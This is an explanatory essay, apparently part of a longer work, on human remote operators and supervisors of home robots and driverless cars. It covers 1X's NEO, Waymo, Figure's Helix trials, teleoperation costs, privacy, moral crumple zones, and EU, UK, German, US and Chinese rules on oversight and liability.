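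Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures so that they hesitate less at intersections where the traffic lights are out. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Removing some of them makes a backlog less likely, but it also removes a human check under unusual conditions. Removing the check is probably worthwhile at a dark traffic light, where the rule is simple and a stopped car causes trouble, but it would be less so at a school bus, where waiting does little harm.

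Waymo stopped adding to the jam by suspending its service, directing the cars to pull over, and bringing them back to their depots in waves. Its cars rarely need a person to tell them how to drive, but that Saturday the company needed people who could decide to take the whole fleet off the road. An agent answering one car's question can't make that decision. The regional control centers that Shneiderman proposed would be well suited to it.

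## Will home robots keep needing remote operators?

Waymo's remote agents mostly answer short questions, but remote operators of today's home humanoids often steer the robot through a whole chore. 1X, which makes the humanoid NEO, treats this work as temporary. Each session gives the company a recording to train on, so NEO should need less help with the same chore later.

Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, suggests selling the operator's work as the product instead. A worker miles away would use a robot to clean a home, hotel or care home. One research firm estimated the world market for home cleaning and maid services at roughly $386 billion in 2024. Crowe also expects the work to produce training data, so a company could pursue both this plan and autonomy for a while. Once the operators are good at the job, the company must choose between paying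 to replace them and finding them more customers.

One reader objected that cleaning by remote control takes as long as cleaning in person. That is a problem for owners who steer the robot themselves, but not for those who hire an operator. Another reader wrote that older people need help now and can't wait for autonomous robots.

### NEO and its remote experts

1X's home robot, NEO, costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Renters must commit to six months (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. Owners can also give it a list of chores and a time to do them.

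The owner books a session with a "1X Expert" for a chore that NEO can't do. At the agreed time, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over the robot. Owners can declare parts of the home off limits and have the software blur people. AINews reports that the experts work in the United States and that the owner has to approve each connection and can end a session at any time. Lights in the rings around NEO's ears change color while a person is in control.

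When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO in October 2025, an operator steered it through every task, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The operator was in another room of the same building, so distance can't explain the slowness. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* suggests that NEO was slow partly because the operator couldn't feel what it was touching. NEO isn't supposed to handle anything hot, sharp or very heavy. According to Scholastic, even with a technician steering it at the home of 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, NEO sometimes dropped a cup, and it struggled with the refrigerator door when the Wi-Fi flickered.

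Børnich told Stern that NEO would do most household tasks by itself when it shipped in 2026. But a day later he wrote that 1X hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot and had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work.

By mid-2026, 1X had 10,000 preorders and was building the robots in Hayward, California, according to *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, a *Los Angeles Times* report carried by the Miami Herald. In July 1X introduced hands with touch sensors, but NEO still needs reliable autonomy to use them well (Vargas, 2026, *Home robots can already walk*). Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota*, reported that month that NEO would reach the first US homes at the end of the year and that operators would steer it at first. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) still described NEO as a robot on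 sale that works under the control of an operator in a headset.

1X promises on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot "works autonomously by default". But OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reports that the company had not specified which functions would run without help at launch. A robot that opens doors by itself but needs an expert's help with laundry would fit that promise and still disappoint someone who bought it to do laundry.

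### Who is steering in the video?

Most people see these robots only in videos. In late October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from six makers for a statement, in the video or on the maker's page, that the robot was acting by itself.

| What the maker stated | Videos |
|---|---|
| The robot acts autonomously | 3, all from Figure |
| Parts of the video are autonomous | 1, from AgiBot |
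| Nothing | 5, from Boston Dynamics, Unitree and UBTech |
| Not checked | 1, from 1X |

None of the ten videos it checked indicated when a person was steering. That is a small sample, and a missing label doesn't prove that a person was steering. Unitree labels some of its other videos as fully autonomous. 1X labeled two scenes in its launch video as autonomous, in which NEO answers the door and puts away dishes, so viewers could infer that a person might be steering in the rest.

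Trade shows have the same problem. At the Robotics Summit in Boston in May 2026, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said that most humanoids people see are either teleoperated or follow very specific paths and chores. The University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* contrasts his account with the event's glossy brochures. A robot that repeats one rehearsed route may be fully autonomous yet useless in an unfamiliar kitchen. A good label would therefore also include whether the robot had practiced in that room and how many attempts the video took.

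### How a session becomes training

An operator's work can improve a robot through a loop:

1. **Demonstration.** An operator steers the robot through a chore while it records the camera pictures and the movements of its joints.
2. **Imitation.** Engineers train a neural network to predict the operator's next movement from the pictures.
3. **Failure.** The robot tries the chore alone. At some point its gripper ends up, say, two centimeters to the left of a cup's handle.
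4. **Correction.** An operator takes over, moves the gripper back to the handle, and lets the robot continue.
5. **Retraining.** Engineers add the correction to the training data, train the network again and install the new version, which then fails somewhere else.

Corrections can improve a robot's performance more than new demonstrations because they show it how to recover from mistakes. Skilled operators rarely miss a handle by two centimeters, so a hundred more good demonstrations would mostly repeat what the network has already learned and might not include a single recovery from that error.

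Recovering from mistakes matters more in long chores. Suppose a network gets one movement in 100 wrong. If it can't recover, every movement after its first mistake is wrong too, but if it has learned to recover, each mistake might spoil only two movements.

| Average number of wrong movements | Chore with 50 movements | Chore with 100 movements |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can't recover | 11 | 37 |
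| It recovers after two movements | 1 | 2 |

If the robot doesn't recover from its mistakes, doubling the length of the chore more than triples the number of wrong movements. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell showed more generally in 2011 that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of a task's length if a machine only copies an expert. It grows roughly in proportion to the length if the expert also shows the machine what to do in the situations it gets itself into, provided its mistakes are recoverable.

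In November 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a model called π*0.6 on demonstrations, operators' corrections and the robot's own practice. Adding the corrections and practice more than doubled how much the robot got done in the same time on some of the hardest tasks. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the operators' corrections and how much from the practice.

Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, argues that robots may never stop needing new demonstrations from remote operators. Every new door handle or package can require another one, and collections of teleoperation data are less than a hundred-thousandth the size of those used to train language models. Operators who can't feel what they touch also move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to copy them. An experiment by Sha and colleagues supports this last point,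 since robots learned a gear task much better from demonstrations in which software had cleaned up the operator's movements.

Rudin wants robots to learn by trial and error in simulation, where they can make millions of attempts without breaking real cups. His company, Flexion, builds software for this, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Cloth and crowded dishwashers are also hard to simulate accurately, which is one reason 1X collects data in real homes. Still, Rudin proposes a fair test for any company that calls its operators temporary. He asks whether it has data showing that its robots need them less over time. 1X hasn't published such data, and the driverless-car companies refused to give Markey theirs.

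### Eight hours of pouring coffee

Fernando Flores is a "senior robotic pilot" at Encord, a San Francisco start-up that records movements and sells the data to robot makers. According to the Miami Herald, he uses mechanical controllers to make a pair of robot arms pick up a coffee pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. He then empties the mug into the pot by hand and repeats the task hundreds of times, sometimes for eight hours a day. He says the repetition can be uncomfortable but insists that the work takes critical thinking.

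Encord's test site in Hayward contains a furnished living room, kitchen and bathroom. One pilot scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk and has the robot put them in an organizer. Others use robots to open refrigerators, whisk liquids or turn a tap on and off, and one spends all day plugging cables into a copy of a data-center rack. People in smart glasses also record video as they sort plates by hand.

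When Flores spills coffee, he deletes the attempt. That makes sense if the robot will simply copy him, but it also discards recordings of how a person recovers from a bad pour, which a robot needs once it starts making its own mistakes. A more useful archive would keep the recovery and mark the mistake before it.

The work of operating and training robots is spreading to places with lower wages. Tutor Intelligence has 100 robots near Boston, and people in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston steer them. China has more than 40 state-owned centers where people train robots. *AI robots' 'physical' education* (Christopher, 2025) describes a large and growing global workforce of such trainers, some of whom teach robots to fold towels.

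Operators are also starting to do housework through robots. In May 2026 Gatsby, a cleaning service in San Francisco, cleaned a US home with a humanoid that someone in Mexico was steering. Its co-founder Aron Frishberg said precise hand and arm movements were still very hard. Encord planned a teleoperation center in Hayward. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects hundreds of operators to find out where robots fail, after which the company can move the work abroad or to the Midwest. He thinks even capable robots will need people for "exception handling".

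### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure hopes to avoid much of this work with Index, its dataset of videos people film of their own chores. Video is much faster to collect than recordings of steering. In *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), more than 50 beginners in nine countries steered simulated robots with their smartphones, producing just over 50 hours of demonstrations in five days. Index takes in 50 hours of video in less than a minute and a half. But an hour of video is less informative than an hour of steering because it doesn't record a robot's movements. Figure had paid its contributors $15 million by September 2026, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). With more than 16 million videos uploaded, that is less than a dollar each.

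That month, Figure tested Helix 2.5, with and without training on Index, in 30 rented homes near San Francisco where the company had collected no data. Staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the beds before each trial, and Figure checked that none of these objects had appeared in the data for the three chores. Figure used a separate version of the network for each chore, trained on that chore elsewhere. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) reports the results.

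| Chore | What counted as success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making the bed | Pillows and blanket in place, blanket flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

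Figure's own text gives the last number as 9 percent. Under Figure's strict rules, a robot had one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and it got no credit if it left one toy on the floor. If a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the trial and counted it as a failure, so operators can't have rescued any of the 237 successes. But Figure chose the homes and the chores and did the scoring, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) said that the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show apartments.

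Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02, which had trained in the same place where it worked. 腾讯科技 reports that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much training data for the chore. This is the best evidence so far that human video can replace some of the work of teaching robots, though half of the chore data was still necessary. When a grasp or fold went wrong, Helix 2.5 sometimes backed away, changed its stance, or walked around the bed to try from the other side, although human video may seem a poor source of corrections because people don't make a robot's mistakes.

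Tony Zhao, who runs the competitor Sunday Robotics, pointed out that Figure's robot failed nearly half the time, and that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places. Sunday's own system had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 percent. The two companies' success rates aren't directly comparable, because each of Figure's towel trials covered four towels. At Sunday's rate, four garments in a row would succeed about 96 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Figure's towels. Some of this large gap may come from the unfamiliar homes in Figure's trials.

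The robot's success rate in homes it had never entered rose from 8 to 56 percent. That is a clear improvement in generalization, though 56 percent is still too low for a household appliance. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing a rival humanoid system, was too harsh when he said the results prove that robots trained by imitation can't generalize at all.

### Ten chores a day

If a robot did ten chores a day, and each had a 56 percent chance of success regardless of the others, all ten would succeed on only 0.3 percent of days, or about once a year:

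0.56¹⁰ ≈ 0.003

If a robot succeeded at each chore 99 percent of the time, all ten would succeed on about 90 percent of days. The difference also matters much to the people who handle the failures. Suppose a company has robots in 10,000 homes, which is about the number of preorders 1X has. Suppose also that an operator needs five minutes to fix each failed chore and can spend six hours of a shift on these fixes.

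| Success per chore | Days when all ten succeed | Failed chores per day | Operators on duty per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.3% | 44,000 | About 610 |
| 90% | 35% | 10,000 | About 140 |
| 99% | 90% | 1,000 | About 14 |

Real failures would cluster in certain homes. A robot that fails at one chore in a dim, crowded apartment will probably fail at others there, so some homes would have many good days and others hardly any. The calculation also assumes that the robot recognizes its failures and that an operator can fix them remotely. An operator can have the robot pick up a dropped toy or towel, but can't repair a broken wine glass.

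Even at 99 percent, the company would need operators, but each could serve about 700 homes. They would mostly fix exceptions rather than clean remotely. Their corrections would also be valuable, because failures would be rare in any one home and the company could learn from a thousand of them a day across the fleet.

### What an hour of remote work costs

Whether a company tries to reach 99 percent depends partly on what its operators cost. Let r be the hourly cost of the robot, w the operator's hourly cost, s the share of the time that an operator has to steer, and v the robot's speed compared with a person's. An hour's worth of human cleaning then costs

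(r + s · w) / v

At $499 a month and two hours of work a day, NEO costs about $8.30 an hour. Suppose that it works at half a person's speed and that an operator costs $25 an hour in the United States or $5 in a country with lower wages.

| Who does the work | Cost of an hour's worth of cleaning |
|---|---|
| US operator steers throughout | $67 |
| Operator abroad steers throughout | $27 |
| Robot works alone, with a US operator 10% of the time | $22 |
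| Robot works alone | $17 |

These wages and speeds are assumptions, but the ranking of the options is informative. With a US operator steering throughout, the robot would cost more than a human cleaner who charges $40 an hour. Moving the operator abroad saves almost as much as making the robot 90 percent autonomous, and it requires no research. Crowe's remote cleaning business therefore makes most sense with low-paid operators, or for customers who can't get a cleaner to come.

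Rudin says that if robots will always need people, those people might as well do the task directly. That argument overlooks the difference in wages, because a lower-paid worker in Mexico can't wash a floor in San Francisco without a robot. But if the savings come mainly from low wages, the robot has moved the labor more than it has reduced it.

1X's plan to use US experts would make regular steering hard to afford. At $25 an hour, 20 hours of help would use up a renter's whole monthly payment, so the payment would cover at most 40 minutes a day, even if the robot itself cost nothing. The sessions could still be worth providing at first for their data, since Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of training data. But the thousandth recording of a folded towel should be worth much less than the first, though it costs as much in wages to make.

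Replacing operators is expensive too. Figure planned to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over the following year. In the example of 10,000 homes with a 56 percent success rate, eight-hour shifts at $25 an hour would cost about $45 million a year, so a small company might do better to keep paying its operators. With a million homes, operators would cost $4.5 billion a year, and the spending on autonomy would be much easier to justify.

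### A stranger's view into the home

A remote cleaner sees much of what an ordinary cleaner sees, but through cameras that can also record it. Blurring faces doesn't hide a letter on the table or a box of medicine, and it fails if the software doesn't detect the face. Guests may not know what it means when the robot's ear rings change color. The operator may also see people who, unlike the owner, haven't agreed to it, such as a babysitter or the neighbors' children.

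Crowe wants 1X to be open about when an operator is in control and to build strong safeguards. He cites Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot at another company and thinks people accept such privacy trade-offs more readily than expected, as they did with Uber and Airbnb. Those services also raised privacy worries, but a robot's remote operator could see people in their bedrooms or getting dressed, which Uber drivers and most Airbnb guests don't.

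Removing the operator wouldn't end the privacy risk, either. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers who labeled pictures to train iRobot's software had shared some of them on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. The pictures came from test versions of the Roomba, which no operator was steering. iRobot said that the people in those homes had agreed to the recording, but they can hardly have expected their pictures to be posted online.

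Børnich told Stern that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 accepts a "social contract", because 1X can't improve the robot without customers' data. But AINews reports that owners can opt out of sharing data entirely. If both are right, owners who opt out will depend on others to supply the recordings. Human video similarly shifts the privacy risk to people who film themselves at home for Index and anyone who walks into the picture.

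A company can reduce the exposure by changing how its operators help. An operator who steers NEO through the laundry needs a live view of the room throughout the job. A robot that does most of the work itself could send a single picture, cropped to the sleeve it can't untangle, and wait for someone to mark where to pull.

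## Who answers for a supervised robot that does harm?

Suppose a home robot sends its operator a cropped picture of a tangled sleeve. The operator marks where to pull, and the robot drags a hot iron off the ironing board onto someone's foot. The operator chose the spot, the maker decided how little of the room the picture would show, and the owner left the iron on. Shneiderman holds that only people can be responsible for what a robot does, as do Boden and colleagues, but that doesn't settle which of these people should answer for the burn. Adding a supervisor can make the question harder, because it adds another person to blame.

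### What fair responsibility requires

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually excused people for harm they couldn't have foreseen or prevented. For someone who looks after a robot, this gives four conditions:

1. Knowledge: the person could tell what the robot was doing and what was likely to follow.
2. Time: the person could understand the problem and respond before the harm happened.
3. Means: the controls allowed a response that would have worked.
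4. Authority: the person's employer allowed that response and wouldn't punish it.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. A supervisor who misses a danger while watching television is responsible for not having looked.

| | Surgeon at a console | Safety driver in a test car | Remote assistant for dozens of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Close view of the operation | View of the road, but perhaps not of what the software has recognized | Whatever the car sends with its question |
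| Time | Sets the pace | Perhaps under a second after a warning | Usually seconds |
| Means | Moves the instruments | Steering wheel and brakes | An answer or a suggested path |
| Authority | Decides how to operate and when to stop | Can take over, but doesn't set the shifts | Can't withdraw the fleet |

A surgeon who cuts in the wrong place normally meets all four conditions. If a piece of an instrument breaks off without warning, the surgeon lacked the knowledge to prevent it, so the hospital or the maker is a better candidate for responsibility.

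A safety driver meets the conditions for responsibility only while the job allows them to pay attention. The driver in the Tempe crash could probably have braked in time, so she bears some responsibility, but she had no authority over the staffing and warnings that Uber chose.

A remote assistant can answer only for the help they give. If an assistant who covers 43 cars watched each for an equal time, they would have a 1 in 43 chance, or about 2 percent, of watching a particular car when it made a mistake. It would be unfair to blame them for a mistake if the car never requested help with it. It is fairer to blame them for a wrong answer to a clear question, as in the school-bus incident, though the company still chose to let the car proceed on a single answer.

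### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complicated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for something they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A company may deliberately arrange for the operator to take the blame, but it can also happen by accident.

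One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed, then jammed and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking too much water was flowing, they shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error".

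The operators had the means and the authority to keep the pumps running, but their instruments gave them false information. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them hid the part played by the control room's designers and by managers, who had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters and cut corners on valve testing.

Elish's account explains these accidents well, but we can't tell from a few famous cases how often operators take the blame. Companies sometimes pay heavily too, as when Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. The Tempe crash fits Elish's account only partly, because the safety driver deserved some but not all of the blame.

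### Responsibility without a supervisor

A company can be responsible for a robot whether or not anyone supervises it. Under strict liability, whoever sells or keeps a dangerous thing must pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody can show they were careless. German law already holds the registered keepers of cars strictly liable. A new EU directive on product liability counts software as a product, so a person injured by a defect in a robot's software can claim from its maker. The directive covers products sold from December 9, 2026. In Britain, insurers compensate the victims of self-driving cars under a 2018 law, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*.

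Courts can also divide responsibility. In August 2025 a Florida jury considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, and awarded punitive damages against the company. Tesla contested the verdict.

Holding the company liable also gives it a reason to make the supervisor's job manageable. Suppose a supervisor costs $30 an hour. Moving from 10 robots per supervisor to 20 saves $1.50 per robot-hour. If the extra missed failures cause $2 of damage per robot-hour, the change costs more than it saves, but it still looks profitable to a company that can leave the supervisor or the victims to pay for the damage. A company that has to pay for the damage itself would stay at 10 robots per supervisor.

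A family might receive compensation for a death, however, and still feel that nobody had answered for it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns its own behavior, its makers may be unable to predict or control it well enough to deserve blame. But the makers control how much they test a robot, where they allow it to work, and whether they respond to early failures. They can deserve blame for those choices even if they didn't predict the movement that caused the harm.

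Supervisory control therefore makes responsibility clear only when the supervisor has a specific decision to make and meets the four conditions.

### Europe's rules on oversight and machines

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
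- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

This list covers knowledge, means and authority but doesn't mention time. It also sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, although a regulator could argue that a badly overloaded person isn't providing the effective oversight the article requires.

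*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause over-reliance. A robot's maker can warn supervisors about complacency, but the company that buys the robot for its warehouse decides how many robots each supervisor watches. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people and give them authority and support.

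Article 14 won't apply soon, and when it does, it won't apply directly to most robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

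The Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on January 20, 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is unusually specific about supervisors, who oversee "autonomous mobile machinery". This machinery must perform its safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. It must also work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risks require.

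Where such a machine needs a supervisor, the regulation allows that person only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position remotely. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine must send an alert when it needs help. The machine can't run with the supervisory system switched off, but nobody has to watch it all the time. This is consistent with the evidence on vigilance, and another provision requires makers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

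An operator who steers a robot through the laundry does far more than this kind of supervisor is allowed to do. Under the regulation's definitions, the operator seems closer to a "driver", who can guide a machine by remote control. A remotely driven machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive. A robot that switches between working alone and being steered may therefore have to meet both sets of rules.

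The regulation also requires makers of self-learning machines to provide for data about the software's safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. These records resemble those of Shneiderman's flight recorder, but they exist only to show national authorities that the machine meets the rules. An operator who wanted to prove that an alert had never arrived would need another legal way to get the data. The new product liability directive gives injured people one by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence.

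### Britain and Germany separate the jobs

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is inside a self-driving vehicle and could take control but isn't controlling it. That person commits no offense if the vehicle drives badly while its self-driving feature is on. This protection has exceptions, and it can end once the car has signaled the person to take over and the time for doing so has run out. The user-in-charge remains responsible for a driver's other duties.

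SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the company behind the self-driving system answers for how the vehicle drives. If a vehicle can travel with nobody ready to drive, it also needs a licensed operator, which under this law is an organization, not the employee at the screen. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that this operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey, and must have a good reputation and enough money. This arrangement directly addresses the moral crumple zone because it gives the duties to organizations that can decide how many staff to employ.

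Most of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 isn't in force yet. Permits for automated passenger services began on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. But CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to its article *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

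Germany has separate rules for supervising a vehicle and for steering one remotely. Since 2021, its road traffic law has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", who can approve a maneuver the vehicle proposes or shut it down, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. An ordinance that took effect on December 1, 2025 began a five-year trial in which people may drive cars from a control station. The remote operator counts as the driver because they do the steering.

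### Proposals in America, manners in China

The United States has no comparable federal law for remote operators. In March 2026, after questioning the driverless-car companies, Senator Markey said he would propose one. The bill would set standards for where remote assistants work, their qualifications, how long signals take to reach them, and what companies must report (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A limit on signal delay would address the time condition only if it also counted the assistant's thinking time.

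Senator Markey had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January. According to his office, it would require reporting of miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries, however remote help is arranged. A California bill, SB 1246, would regulate remote assistants, remote drivers and local technicians and impose civil penalties for violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

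Chinese rules focus more on human likeness. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. Providers would have to tell users they were dealing with an AI, and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. A talking companion robot could fall under such rules, but a silent humanoid that moves boxes would not. Industry groups in Shanghai issued voluntary guidelines for humanoids in 2024, covering human dignity, risk warnings and emergency response. A national framework for humanoid standards followed in early 2026.

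| Law or proposal | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Control |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Control and the machine's physical safety |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Control and results, since cars must be as safe as careful human drivers |
| German rules on driverless and remotely driven vehicles | Control |
| Markey's planned bill and SB 1246 | Control |
| AV Safety Data Act | Results |
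| China's draft on human-like AI services | Human-like cues |
| Shanghai's guidelines on humanoids | Robots with a human form, without binding force |

None of these rules bans a human shape, but some affect it indirectly. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, and engineers are still writing the standard for robots that have to balance.

### Telling people that someone is steering

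Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, it requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not require anyone to tell people that a human is in control.

This has an odd result for a robot like the one in Hriscu and colleagues' experiment. Under Article 50, a company using it to greet visitors in Europe would have to tell them when a language model was choosing the replies, unless that was obvious, but not when a hidden person was typing them.

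Other rules help only a little. The Machinery Regulation requires makers of self-learning machines to design them to explain their planned actions clearly to operators, but it doesn't require anyone to tell guests who is steering. From January 7, 2027, Britain will restrict the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. That should stop a carmaker from hiding its reliance on a human driver, but it doesn't cover a video of a humanoid folding towels.

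European data protection law comes closest to requiring that people in a home be told about a robot's remote staff. A company that collects pictures of identifiable people generally has to tell them what it does with the pictures and who receives them, which should include remote staff. But a written notice is usually enough, and a babysitter may never see the one the robot's owner accepted.

1X's colored ear lights go further than Article 50 requires. A rule based on them would need one signal for when a person is steering the robot and another for when a person can see through its cameras, because an operator who only marks a spot in a picture is still looking into someone's home.
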